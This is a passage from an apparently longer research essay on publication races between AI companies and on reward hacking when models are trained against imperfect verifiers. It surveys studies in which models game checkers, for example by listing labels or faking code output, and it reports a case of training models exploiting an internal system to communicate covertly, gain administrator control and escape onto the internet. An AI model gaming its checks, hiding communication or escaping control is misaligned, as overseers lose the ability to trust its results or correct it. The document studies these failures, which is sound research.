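Let $V = 10$ and $L = 20$, so a public mistake hurts the company twice as much as a success helps it, and let $k = 1$, so a week of checking removes about 63% of the remaining risk. Suppose the company starts with a 40% chance of being wrong. If rivals publish at a rate of one every ten weeks ($h = 0.1$), it would check for about fifteen days and publish when that chance had fallen to 4.5%. If they publish at a rate of one every two weeks ($h = 0.5$), it would check for only about six days and publish with a 16.7% chance of being wrong.

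The company in this model is honest and careful, and it knows its error rate. It dislikes errors but also dislikes losing the race.

$L$ includes only the company's own losses. Suppose a wrong result also causes referees and later researchers a loss of 20. A company that had to bear this loss too would tolerate an 8.3% chance of error instead of 16.7%. If only half of all errors are discovered, the company's own expected loss from an error falls from 20 to 10, and it tolerates a 33.3% chance. This makes large releases worrying, because when few people read most of the papers, many errors may go unnoticed and cause the publisher no loss.

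If an automated verifier checks ten times faster ($k = 10$), the company uses part of the speedup to make fewer mistakes and part to publish sooner. The tolerated error falls from 16.7% to 2.4%, and the checking time falls from six days to two. If it had kept checking for six days, the error would have fallen below 0.01%.

This improvement disappears if rivals speed up by the same factor. The formula depends on $h$ and $k$ only through their ratio, so if AI makes rivals publish ten times as often and checking ten times faster, the tolerated error returns to 16.7%.

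### Errors the verifier cannot see

The model so far assumes that enough checking will find any error, but real verifiers cannot detect some kinds of error. In Google DeepMind's Erdős trial, some answers were valid but rested on a misreading of the question, which no proof checker would have caught.

Let $f$ be the probability of an error that the verifier cannot see. Checking reduces only the rest of the risk, and when the company publishes, the total probability of error is

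$$f + \frac{h(V - Lf)}{(h+k)L}.$$

With $f = 5\%$ and $h = 0.5$, this comes to 20% at the original checking speed. Checking ten times faster reduces it to 7.1%, but no further increase in speed can bring it below 5%.

The formula is easier to understand when rearranged as a weighted average:

$$\frac{k}{h+k}\,f \;+\; \frac{h}{h+k}\cdot\frac{V}{L}.$$

The break-even error rate, above which publishing would lose the company money on average, is $V/L$, or 50% here. Faster checking moves the result away from the break-even rate and towards $f$, while more competition moves it back towards break-even. Once $k$ is much larger than $h$, the verifier cannot detect nearly all of the remaining errors, so buying a faster version of it barely helps.

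The floor $f$ can also rise, because training a generator against a verifier can teach it to make errors that the verifier misses. In the example, faster checking cut the total from 20% to 7.1%. If training raised $f$ from 5% to about 18.5%, the total would return to 20%, even though the verifier was very fast and the company saw almost no failures by the time it published.

### Do real scientific races look like this?

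Economists have studied this trade-off for human researchers. *Researcher's Dilemma* (Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti, 2013) begins with Charles Darwin, who in 1856 was torn between writing a complete account of natural selection and publishing a short paper quickly. Two years later, he received a manuscript from Alfred Russel Wallace, realized he might lose priority, and settled for a sketch of his views.

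In their model, two researchers have breakthroughs at random times and keep them secret. Each then decides how long to let the idea mature before publishing. A researcher doesn't know whether she has a competitor until the competitor publishes first, but she knows that the longer she waits, the more likely it is that someone else has had the same breakthrough. When breakthroughs arrive at a constant rate, both researchers wait the same fixed time. They publish when the value of the work is growing no faster than the risk of losing it, as in the illustration above.

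Their model gives a more precise answer than "competition is bad for quality". If researchers get better at *discovering* ideas, they fear each other more and publish less mature work. If they get better at *developing* ideas, each extra week of work is worth more, so they wait longer and publish better work. AI does both. A generator that finds proofs faster makes rivals more dangerous, and a verifier that checks proofs faster makes patience more rewarding. The overall effect on quality depends on which improves more. (In the illustration, faster checking can shorten the wait, because the verifier soon runs out of errors to find. The published work still gets better.)

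Bobtcheff and colleagues also consider a race between a fast researcher and a slow one. The fast one lets her ideas mature longer because she has less to fear from her rival. The slow one rushes, and her work gets worse as the gap between them grows. If AI companies behave the same way, the worst-checked results should come from companies that are behind. The October release does not fit this well, since a company that could prove the 7/8 bound on the zeta function was hardly behind in mathematics.

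Secrecy can also make people more careful. In *Negative Results in Science*, Bobtcheff, Levy and Mariotti study two players who privately receive good or bad news about the same risky project. If one player hasn't moved yet, she may have found a problem the other missed. Players therefore gather more evidence and move later when bad news is more likely to be private. AI companies rarely publish their failures, so a company with a proof that settles a famous problem might reasonably wonder why no one else has announced one, and check again.

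The best evidence that races lower quality comes from research on protein structures. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) uses the Protein Data Bank, a public archive where biologists deposit the three-dimensional structures they have worked out. The archive suits the question unusually well because it records when each team collected its data and when it deposited the structure. It also calculates or independently validates how well each structure fits the experimental data, so researchers cannot improve the measure of fit by describing their work more persuasively.

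Hill and Stein analysed 20,434 structures, each the first for its protein. They used facts that researchers knew before starting, such as the organism and the number of earlier papers about the protein, to predict how heavily each structure would be cited. They compared promising proteins, at the 90th percentile of predicted citations, with unpromising ones at the 10th. About 6% of the unpromising proteins were in a race between two teams, and the share was about 4 percentage points higher for the promising ones. Teams also finished structures of the promising proteins more than two months sooner, and those structures were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

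Promising proteins might be harder to solve, but controlling for protein size reduced the quality gap by only about 10%. Hill and Stein also compared ordinary laboratories with structural-genomics groups, which map many kinds of protein and publish papers on only about a fifth of their structures, so they have much less reason to race. Their promising structures were also worse than their unpromising ones, but by much less. This difference between the two kinds of laboratory implies that competition lowered the quality of promising structures by about 0.4 standard deviations.

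The groups also differ in other ways, but this comparison is better evidence than the raw gap because any hidden difficulty of promising proteins should affect both kinds of laboratory.

Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment with 309 structural biologists. They told some to imagine that a rival was probably working on the same project, and others that a rival was unlikely. The first group said they would finish in 11 months and the second in 17, but the first group scored only 3.4% lower on an index of the checks they would do before submitting, such as replicating key experiments. They may have planned to save time by working harder, or they may have been reluctant to admit they would skip checks. A larger survey of 8,237 researchers across several sciences found broadly similar effects, but only about 8% of the people contacted completed it.

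Rushed structures were expensive to fix. Later teams closed about three-quarters of the quality gap, but the first improvement took 3.1 years on average. They usually had to start again by growing new crystals. Hill and Stein estimate the cost of this repeated work since 1971 at between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion.

Publishing early may do less harm in mathematics. Someone who finds a gap in a proof can often repair that step and keep the rest, and more people can look for gaps once the proof is public. If repairs take little work, publishing quickly may be good for everyone. An error does more harm when other results depend on the faulty one, as OpenAI's proof about Hilbert's tenth problem depends on two other new papers.

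Losing a race is also less disastrous than the illustration assumes. Hill and Stein (2023), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that teams who lost a race to solve a protein were only 2.6% less likely to publish, although winners got more attention. If the loser still receives some value $S$, the formula for tolerated error uses $V - S$ instead of $V$. If $S$ is half of $V$, the tolerated error halves, from 16.7% to 8.3%. Some journals, including *eLife* and *PLOS Biology*, have promised not to penalise papers for coming second, which should lower the tolerated error if authors believe them.

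### Does competition also weaken the verifiers?

So far the company has chosen only when to publish. It also chooses its verifier, and competition can affect that choice. Suppose it has two options. A careful verifier has $k = 1$ and misses 5% of results as undetectable errors. A quick one has $k = 10$ but a floor of 20%. With the same $V$ and $L$ as before, and a 40% chance of error at the start, the best the company can do with each is:

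| Verifier | Error, weak competition ($h=0.1$) | Payoff | Error, strong competition ($h=0.5$) | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 9.1% | 6.6 | 20.0% | 3.9 |
| Quick | 20.3% | 5.7 | 21.4% | 5.0 |

With weak competition, the company prefers the careful verifier. With strong competition, it switches to the quick one because it is then much more likely to publish first, even though keeping the careful one would give a slightly lower error rate. In that case, competition has more than doubled the error rate, from 9.1% to 21.4%, and the quick verifier cannot detect most of the remaining errors.

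There is little evidence that real companies publish before checking is finished. Developers do choose verifiers partly for price and speed, as *Tulu 3* did with GPT-4o. But that choice reduced accuracy only slightly, and anyone with a budget would have made it even without competitors.

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes a more troubling case, in which OpenAI kept training models after it caught them exploiting its systems. For more than two months, models in training exploited an internal software-management system, first to pass messages to each other and later to gain administrator control. OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed in early July. The company removed the models' access, patched the holes and continued training. Within days the models had found a new way to communicate through the same system, and soon afterwards they escaped onto the internet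 and attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

The patches closed the route the models had used, but did not undo whatever the models had learned from two months of successful exploitation. Going back to an earlier version would have taken time and computing. Competition makes that time more valuable, so it may have influenced OpenAI's decision not to go back. But restarting a large training run is expensive even for a company with no competitors, and OpenAI may have believed the patches were enough. The case shows that a developer will continue training after finding serious exploits, but not that competition was the reason.

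Rogero also expects checking code to become a bigger bottleneck than writing it as coding agents outpace the verifiers. If so, companies will be more tempted to use a quick verifier, because a careful one will hold up each release.

### Reasons to wait

Embarrassment gives companies some reason to be careful. In the illustration, doubling $L$ halves the tolerated error when the verifier has no blind spots. After Kevin Weil's false claim about ten Erdős problems, OpenAI had outside mathematicians read its next famous result before announcing it. One change of practice is weak evidence, though, and fear of embarrassment probably makes companies more careful with headline results than with large batches, because withdrawing three manuscripts out of 722 is less humiliating than withdrawing a proof of a famous conjecture.

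The increasing speed of formalisation is a stronger reason for optimism. Anthropic's agents formalised Fermat's Last Theorem almost nine times faster in November than in September. In October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, and had the proof in Lean the next day. OpenAI published both versions a week later (*Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, 2026). When a formal proof takes a day, a company loses very little by waiting for it. Readers can also start to ask why a result has no formal proof, which makes publishing without one more embarrassing.

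A faster prover does not, however, speed up comparing the formal statement with the informal claim. Outside mathematics and some kinds of software, there is often nothing to formalise, so a proof kernel cannot check, for example, whether a biologist's crystals were good enough.

Some companies slow down voluntarily. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. In the illustration, a company that waits six weeks under strong competition has a 5% chance of still being first, so Anthropic either sees the race as slower than that or values things besides winning.

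The delay concerns the safety of models, not the correctness of published research, so it is only indirect evidence about checking. Waiting alone gives a company time to check, but its effect on the wider race looks small. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the six-week training delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The effect is presumably this small in part because Anthropic's smaller-scale research and its competitors' work both continue.

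If all the companies waited together, none would lose its place. In the model, such an agreement lowers $h$ for everyone, and each company then chooses to check more. But competitors that agree to hold back their products may be breaking antitrust law. In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow waiver to allow safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question for the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

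Scientists have sometimes relied on custom instead of a formal agreement. In the early days of structural biology, when a team announced that it had grown crystals of a protein, other teams usually left the structure for that team to work out. Hill and Stein report that this custom collapsed as the field grew and unsolved proteins became scarce. AI companies competing for a shrinking list of famous problems would probably find such a custom even harder to keep.

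Journals and archives are better placed to act, because they can set conditions for publication without the companies having to agree on anything. They could, for instance, require a formal proof wherever one is easy to produce. They could also let a company deposit an encrypted, dated copy of its proof, much as First Proof's organisers encrypted their own answers. The company would then keep its claim to priority while it finished checking, and publish the proof afterwards. This would help less if a company mainly wants publicity, because an encrypted file would attract little.

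## How can training raise a verifier's approval while correctness falls?

Training a generator against a verifier can make the generator produce more of the errors that the verifier misses. Moya and colleagues worked out when this happens. They assume a fixed verifier that accepts every correct output, so its only mistakes are accepting incorrect outputs. They also assume that training continuously moves the generator's parameters in the direction that raises the reward fastest.

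### Acceptance and the hacked share

Under these assumptions, each output is correct, an accepted error, or rejected. Let $p_G$, $p_H$ and $p_N$ be the probabilities that the generator produces each kind. The acceptance rate is $p = p_G + p_H$, and the hacked share is $q = p_H/p$.

Every accepted output earns a reward of 1 and every other output earns 0, so the average reward is $p$. Training may still raise or lower $q$ as a side effect.

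Correctness is $p_G = p(1-q)$. Writing a prime for the rate of change during training,

$$p_G' = (1-q)\,p' - p\,q'.$$

The first term is what the generator gains as the verifier accepts more of its work. The second is what it loses as the accepted work shifts towards errors. Correctness falls while the reward rises when

$$p\,q' > (1-q)\,p'.$$

Correctness can rise even while errors make up a growing share of accepted outputs. If the acceptance rate climbs quickly enough, the generator can produce more correct outputs and more accepted errors at the same time, because fewer of its outputs are rejected.

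### The simplest case

Suppose there is one problem with three possible outputs: a correct one, an accepted error and a rejected one. Each has an adjustable score, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that score. Training raises the score of the correct output at rate $p_G(1-p)$ and the score of the accepted error at rate $p_H(1-p)$. Both outputs earn the same reward, but the one the generator already produces more often is rewarded more often, so its score rises faster.

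The log-odds of accepted errors against correct outputs, $\log(p_H/p_G)$, therefore change at the rate

$$(1-p)(p_H - p_G) = p(1-p)(2q-1).$$

Errors increase relative to correct outputs only if they make up more than half of what the verifier accepts. Training changes nothing if the verifier accepts every output or none, because the factor $p(1-p)$ is then zero and there is no difference in reward to learn from.

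Here are two generators that are both correct 10% of the time:

| | Generator A | Generator B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 10% | 10% |
| Accepted error | 15% | 85% |
| Rejected | 75% | 5% |
| Hacked share $q$ | 60% | 89% |
| Rate of change of log-odds | 0.0375 | 0.0375 |
| Rate of change of acceptance | +0.0534 | +0.0041 |
| Rate of change of correctness | +0.0191 | −0.0029 |

The odds shift towards errors equally fast in A and B. But A still has many rejected outputs for training to replace, so its correct outputs and its errors both become more common. Because B has almost no rejected outputs left, its errors become more common mainly by replacing correct outputs.

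For this simple generator, the condition for falling correctness works out to

$$p > \frac{2-q}{2(1-q+q^2)}.$$

With A's hacked share, correctness falls only once the verifier accepts more than 92% of outputs. With B's, the threshold is 61%.

Under the equations, A's correctness rises from 10% to a peak of about 23%, when the verifier accepts 81% of its outputs, and then declines. By the time acceptance reaches 99%, correctness has fallen to 12%, and it continues toward zero. A developer who checked correctness only in the first part of the run would conclude that training was working. If A had started with a hacked share below one half, the errors would have died out instead.

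### How shared features move the threshold

A real generator does not have a separate score for each output. The same parameters produce all of them, so an update that makes one output more likely also makes similar outputs more likely. Let $s_G$, $s_H$ and $s_N$ be the gradients of $\log p_G$, $\log p_H$ and $\log p_N$, which point in the directions that make each kind of output more common. Moya and colleagues prove that the hacked share grows exactly when

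$$(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N) \;+\; q\,\lVert s_H - s_G\rVert^2 > 0.$$

The second term is *hack bias*. It is never negative, and it tends to grow with the hacked share because accepted errors influence the generator in proportion to their share of the accepted work. The first term is *correctness-to-hack leakage*. It is positive when the changes that favour correct outputs over rejected ones also favour accepted errors over correct outputs. In the three-output example, leakage is −1 and the squared distance is 2, which gives $2q-1$ and the threshold of one half.

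Leakage could arise when programming problems are so hard that most rejected programs are honest attempts with a bug, while the wrong programs that get accepted just hard-code the answers the tests expect. Because a working program looks a lot like a buggy honest attempt, training that makes the buggy attempts less likely may also make honest attempts in general less likely and hard-coding more likely, even if hard-coding was rare to begin with. If most of the rejected programs were instead botched attempts at hard-coding, training against them would favour honest work.

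Moya and colleagues tested this in a small simulation in which each output has four numerical features. One feature averages +1 for accepted errors and −1 for correct outputs. They varied its average for rejected outputs and started every run with a hacked share of 30%. When that average was −1.5, errors could initially gain from any starting share, and correctness soon fell. At −0.5, errors could initially gain only from a starting share above 25%, and correctness rose before falling. At +0.5, the threshold was 75%, and correctness rose throughout. Correctness can therefore rise or fall from the same hacked share, depending on the rejected outputs, and an audit of accepted work alone would miss this.

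### Why the training record is not enough

A developer can log every prompt, output, verdict and parameter of a training run. Moya and colleagues prove that even this complete record is not, in general, enough to determine whether the verifier accepted any incorrect outputs.

The argument compares two possible worlds with the same generator and verifier, one where every accepted output is correct and one where some are wrong. Correctness affects training only through the verifier's verdicts, which are the same in both worlds, so the training records are also the same. Any alarm computed from the record therefore goes off equally often in both.

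A developer can know that some accepted outputs are wrong without knowing which ones. The record would be the same if the correct outputs were the errors and the errors were correct. A monitor that judges a particular accepted output from that record would therefore give the same answer in both cases and be wrong in one. Any automatic correction based on the record has the same problem, because an update that makes errors rarer in one case makes correct outputs rarer in the other.

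The usual penalty for drifting away from the starting generator has the same limitation. It restricts how far the generator moves, but not whether it moves towards errors. The restriction can also be weak. With an initial acceptance rate of 25% and a penalty weight $\beta$ of 0.1, Moya and colleagues' upper bound on the change in the probability of accepted errors is more than 100 percentage points, so it doesn't rule out any change.

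These results assume that the verifier never changes and that nobody knows anything about correctness beyond its verdicts. The second assumption is often false. A programmer can see that a function that hard-codes three answers is not a sorting function, and a mathematician can recognise a trivial reading of a problem. Monitoring may therefore still work, but the monitor needs information from somewhere other than the verifier. The results also assume that the verifier never rejects correct work, but this matters less because dropping the assumption only makes the record more ambiguous.

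### Correcting training with audits

Audits can provide the missing information. Moya and colleagues propose *projected audit correction*, which audits a random sample of the accepted outputs and estimates which change to the parameters would make the errors found there more common. It removes the part of that change that would affect the acceptance rate, then moves the parameters in the opposite direction. This doesn't change how fast acceptance grows, so if the verifier rejects no correct work, as assumed here, any reduction the correction makes in accepted errors comes with an equal increase in correct outputs. The correction must still be strong enough to outweigh the reward's push towards errors.

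The researchers used a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B. The model had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a rule table, giving a twelve-digit answer. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Every prompt also contained a hint whose last two digits were right but whose other ten contained an error, so the verifier would always accept a copied hint even though it was wrong. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained the model on a mixture of correct solutions, copied hints and rejected answers.

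| After 20 rounds | Accepted | Correct | Average number of audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 30.5% | – |
| Verifier reward only | 99.4% | 2.2% | 0 |
| Correction, auditing every accepted output | 98.9% | 97.2% | 293 |
| Correction, auditing a quarter of them | 99.5% | 95.2% | 72 |

Without audits, the model's outputs almost always passed the verifier but were almost always wrong. This was much worse than in the simplest case, where a three-output generator with the same starting point would still be correct about 27% of the time when acceptance reached 99.4%. Shared features are a likely reason for the difference, although the training method also differed from the smooth climb in the theory.

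The projection step mattered less than the audits. Under full auditing, a simpler version without it ended with 98.4% correctness, slightly higher than the full method. The simpler version improved more slowly, reaching 65.6% after five rounds, compared with 85.0% for the full method.

This was an easy test for audits. The researchers had planted a single shortcut and taught the model to use it, so even a few audits would find many examples, and the audits never made mistakes. Rare or varied errors would be harder to find, and the method guarantees nothing about accepted outputs that have no chance of being audited.

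### Listing labels instead of finding a rule

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, found a shortcut that nobody had planted. They gave models logic puzzles that describe the cars of several trains and label which trains go east. The model has to propose a rule that explains the labels, such as "a train goes east if it carries a red car". The verifier applies the proposed rule to the trains in the puzzle and checks that every label is correct.

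A model can pass the verifier by listing the answers (train 0 goes east, train 3 goes east, and so on) instead of finding a rule. To catch this, Helff and colleagues renamed the trains and cars but kept their colours and other properties. A real rule still works after the renaming, but a list fails because it uses the old names.

They ran 1,000 puzzles in four tiers of difficulty. These are some results for the 250 hardest, with the hacked share calculated from their figures:

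| Model | Solved with a real rule | Passed by listing | Hacked share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 puzzle | under 1% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 44% | 59 puzzles | about 35% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 18 puzzles | about 24% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | none | 0% |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 184 puzzles | about 96% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | none | 0% |

GPT-5 nano passed the original verifier on about 77% of the hardest puzzles, which would make it the best model here by that measure, but it had found a real rule for 3%.

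Helff and colleagues suggest that models use extra computation to exploit the verifier. At high effort, GPT-5 mini took more shortcuts than at low effort, but it also properly solved over five times as many of the hardest puzzles. In some answers, GPT-5 phrased the list as a rule: a train goes east if it has this particular car, or that one, and so on. Helff and colleagues read this as a sign of pressure to conceal the shortcut, but GPT-5 may have phrased it that way just because the instructions asked for a rule.

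Helff and colleagues found no listing of labels by the models they classify as trained without RLVR. However, they had to presume how OpenAI trained its models, and some models trained with RLVR did not list labels either. The open model Olmo-3 32B never listed labels, while Olmo-3.1 32B, which had more RLVR training, did so on 13 of the 1,000 puzzles.

A controlled experiment gives better evidence about the cause. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model on these puzzles, one against the original verifier and one against a verifier that renames the trains. With the original verifier, the reward and the true score rose together until about step 250. The true score then levelled off while the reward kept climbing, and by step 500 the gap between them was about 3.5 points out of 10. With the renaming verifier, the gap stayed near zero.

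The true score stalled instead of falling, so $p\,q'$ and $(1-q)\,p'$ roughly cancelled. This was only one pair of runs, but the verifier was the only difference between them.

### Seven flawed verifiers and an exact one

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of verifier flaw on one task. The task used access-control programs, which allow or block a request based on ten features, such as the user's role and the tool requested. Only 124,416 requests are possible, so a computer can work out exactly which features decided each case. The generator, a 4-billion-parameter model, had to explain a decision by naming those features. The exact score rewards naming the features that mattered and penalises naming others.

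The researchers then trained the model for 150 steps against the exact verifier and against seven kinds of flawed verifier, and measured the exact score throughout. The exact score started at 0.731.

| Verifier used for training | Exact score afterwards |
|---|---|
| Exact | 0.838 and 0.905 (two runs) |
| Has an outdated copy of the program, with one rule missing | 0.875 and 0.840 |
| Language model extracts the named features | 0.865 |
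| Cannot tell some similar features apart | 0.844 and 0.806 |
| Misreads each feature at random, 5% of the time | 0.821 |
| Same, 15% of the time | 0.678 and 0.648 |
| Same, 30% of the time | 0.641 |
| Checks only that the explanation states the right decision | 0.714 |
| Checks that the important features are named, ignores extra ones | 0.692 |
| Checks that the named features are enough to settle the decision | 0.667 and 0.639 |

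The last two verifiers do not penalise irrelevant features, and the model learned to pad its explanations with them. In one case it named eight features when only three had determined the outcome. In the first run with the verifier in the last row, that verifier gave the final model a score of 0.940 on new cases, but the model's exact score was 0.667, lower than before training.

The verifier that checked only the decision failed differently. The model nearly always stated the right decision, so the verifier passed almost every explanation, and the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps. This follows from the $p(1-p)$ factor in the simplest case, which is zero when the verifier accepts everything.

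The outdated verifier did surprisingly little harm. It often gave the wrong score, but it still usually ranked better explanations above worse ones, and the training method depends mostly on the ranking. Arunkumar and colleagues therefore recommend measuring, before training, how often a verifier ranks the worse of two explanations higher. The decision-only verifier did this about 50% of the time, which is chance level, and the one in the last row did it 21% of the time.

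They also found that, for a given rate of ranking mistakes, verifiers that score too generously on average did 2.3 times as much damage as those that score too harshly. When they repeated the experiments with different software and models, generous verifiers again did more damage, but the ratio was very uncertain, ranging from 1.0 to 10.5. The verifier in the last row lowered the exact score in all ten repeat runs, by 0.017 to 0.096 compared with exact training. The drop in the original experiments was 0.218, and the researchers could not explain the difference. The direction of the effect therefore seems much more reliable than its size.

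### Random and exploitable errors

Other experiments find that training can tolerate a lot of verifier error. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems and deliberately corrupted the test results. When they reversed all the results for a randomly chosen 20% of problems at each step, the final score stayed within one percentage point of normal training, and at 30% the loss was about two points. (The uncertainty at 20% allows a loss of up to 2.9 points.)

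These findings are compatible with the others because the errors were random. Suppose a verifier accepts 5% of wrong outputs. If it does so at random, every wrong output has a 5% chance of passing each time, while a correct one always passes, so the generator gains nothing by learning to produce any kind of wrong output. But if the verifier always accepts one particular kind, which makes up 5% of the wrong outputs, the generator can learn to produce that kind every time. An audit before training would find the same error rate in both cases.

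For random errors, the important quantity is the difference between the average reward for a correct output and for a wrong one. In terms of the error rates $\rho^+$ (wrong outputs accepted) and $\rho^-$ (correct outputs rejected), this is

$$J = (1-\rho^-) - \rho^+ .$$

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows that if $J$ is positive, training still pushes the generator towards correct outputs, but more slowly. If $J$ is zero, the generator learns nothing, and if $J$ is negative, it learns to produce incorrect outputs. In Plesner and colleagues' experiment, reversing 20% of the results leaves $J$ at 0.6.

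Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random and exploitable errors directly. They trained small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and built different mistakes into the verifier. These are the results for Qwen3-1.7B:

| Wrong answers that the verifier accepts | Correct after training |
|---|---|
| None | 85.6% |
| Half, chosen at random | 82.2% |
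| Any within 10% of the right answer | 69.2% |
| Any containing the word "Certainly" | 64.3% |
| Any containing the word "python" | 0.6% |

The two trigger words had very different effects because the model used them differently. With "Certainly", it put the word at the start and then mostly did the sum as usual, but it stopped improving because every answer now passed. With "python", it wrote Python code and made up the output. The model got 20.6% of the sums right before training, so rewarding this habit destroyed an ability it already had.

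The exploit disappeared when it earned less reward than solving the task. When the verifier accepted "python" answers only half the time, the model did not use the trigger and learned almost normally.

Lowering a verifier's error rate can even make the trained model less accurate. Egashira and colleagues changed the verifier that accepts near misses so that it accepted them on only one side of the right answer. It then accepted fewer wrong answers, but the models trained with it ended up less accurate, apparently because the reward pushed them to overestimate or underestimate.

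Wrongly rejecting correct results did less damage in these experiments, partly because models could learn to avoid the rejections. When the verifier rejected every answer written in English, the Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, and its accuracy recovered.

Random errors can do harm. Plesner and colleagues corrupted all the attempts at a problem together, so most problems still gave a clean comparison between good and bad attempts. When they instead reversed the results of individual attempts at a rate of 10%, the best score fell from 0.900 to 0.864. Gupta and Joshi cite a case in which Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% of rewards reversed, although $J$ was 0.4, for which the theory predicts only slower learning.

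Not every systematic error leads to hacking, because the generator has to produce the exploit by chance before training can reinforce it. Egashira and colleagues repeated the "python" experiment with a Qwen model that had already been trained to follow instructions. The model never wrote the word, so the flaw did no harm. Gupta and Joshi describe a similar result with tests that were weak by accident. The weak tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.2, and the model did not exploit them more as training went on.

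A few training examples can change the starting point, though. Gupta and Joshi studied Countdown-Code, an environment where a model can overwrite the program that tests it. With reinforcement learning alone, only two of eight models learned to do this. In another experiment, they first trained six models on example solutions, 1.2% of which contained the hack. Two of the six then began hacking within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed.

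## What goes wrong when the verifier is itself a trained model?

Exact verifiers can't check most research. No exact rule settles whether medical advice is sound or whether an experiment supports its conclusion. Even checking against an answer key can miss errors in the reasoning. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) point out in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that a model can reach the right number through flawed logic.

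Developers who want to train on such work therefore use learned verifiers. A *judge* is a language model that reads the output and returns a verdict or a score. A *rubric* is a checklist for each question, and the reward depends on how many items the judge marks as met. A *process reward model* scores a solution step by step, so it can penalise bad reasoning that ends in a correct answer.

Trained verifiers can respond to the wrong features of a text. Gupta and Joshi cite judges that approve an answer of a single colon. They also describe a generator trained against a process reward model. When researchers rephrased its solutions, 43% of the gain in reward vanished, because much of what the generator had learned was wording.

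### How true quality rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurement of this problem in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a large scoring model, the "gold" model, as the ground truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, most of which they used to train smaller "proxy" scorers. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked its gold score.

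They optimised in two ways. In *best-of-n*, the language model writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks its favourite. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's score is the reward. They measured how far the generator had moved from its starting point by

$$d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}})},$$

where $\pi_{\text{init}}$ is the generator before optimisation, $\pi$ is the generator afterwards, and KL is the same measure of drift as in the RLVR penalty. The gold score $R$, set to zero at the start, followed

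$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ come from fitting the curves to data separately for each method. Roughly, $\alpha$ describes how much real improvement each unit of distance brings, and $\beta$ describes how quickly that improvement declines.

Both curves rise, peak and fall, while the proxy's score keeps rising past the peak. For best-of-n, the peak is at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and the gain is gone at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at $d = \exp(\alpha/\beta - 1)$, and the gain is gone at about 2.7 times that distance.

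For best-of-n, the distance is exactly $d^2 = \log n - (n-1)/n$. If quality peaked when the proxy chose among 10 answers, the quality formula implies that the highest-scoring answer among about 740 would be no better than one picked at random. Gao and colleagues fitted this quality curve on values of $n$ up to 1,000 and then confirmed that it still held at 60,000.

Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so quality fell more slowly. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Penalising drift from the starting point had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. Larger generators gained less from optimisation, but they did not exploit the proxy more.

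*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the decline also occurs in methods that learn directly from people's preferences, without a separate scorer, and that it fits the same formula as in reinforcement learning.

Later work also found much more abrupt failures than these curves show. Gupta and Joshi describe ten training runs against a yes-or-no judge on mathematics problems. Five collapsed, mostly into empty answers, which took over within about 170 steps. In another study, 94% of outputs became just the words "Thought Process:", which the judge accepted. A developer who fitted a smooth curve to the early part of such a run would not have predicted the collapse. Gao and colleagues had warned that their curves might break down once models became capable of manipulating the scorer, but a model needs little capability to produce an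 empty answer.

### What a better judge fixes

An obvious remedy is to use a better judge. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested how much this helps. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 12,519 medical questions, and another copy on 19,806 science questions. Each question had its own rubric, with items such as "Lists at least three symptoms of X." The reward was

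$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k g_k}{\sum_k w_k},$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of item $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the judge decides that the answer satisfies the item and 0 if not.

Mahmoud and colleagues ran the training once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong and much more expensive one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models from different companies graded the same answers on the same rubrics, but only for evaluation. Every 25 steps, the researchers calculated what share of the items that the judge had newly begun to credit were rejected by all three panel models.

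| Judge used for training | Agreement with panel | Wrong new credits, medical | Wrong new credits, science |
|---|---|---|---|
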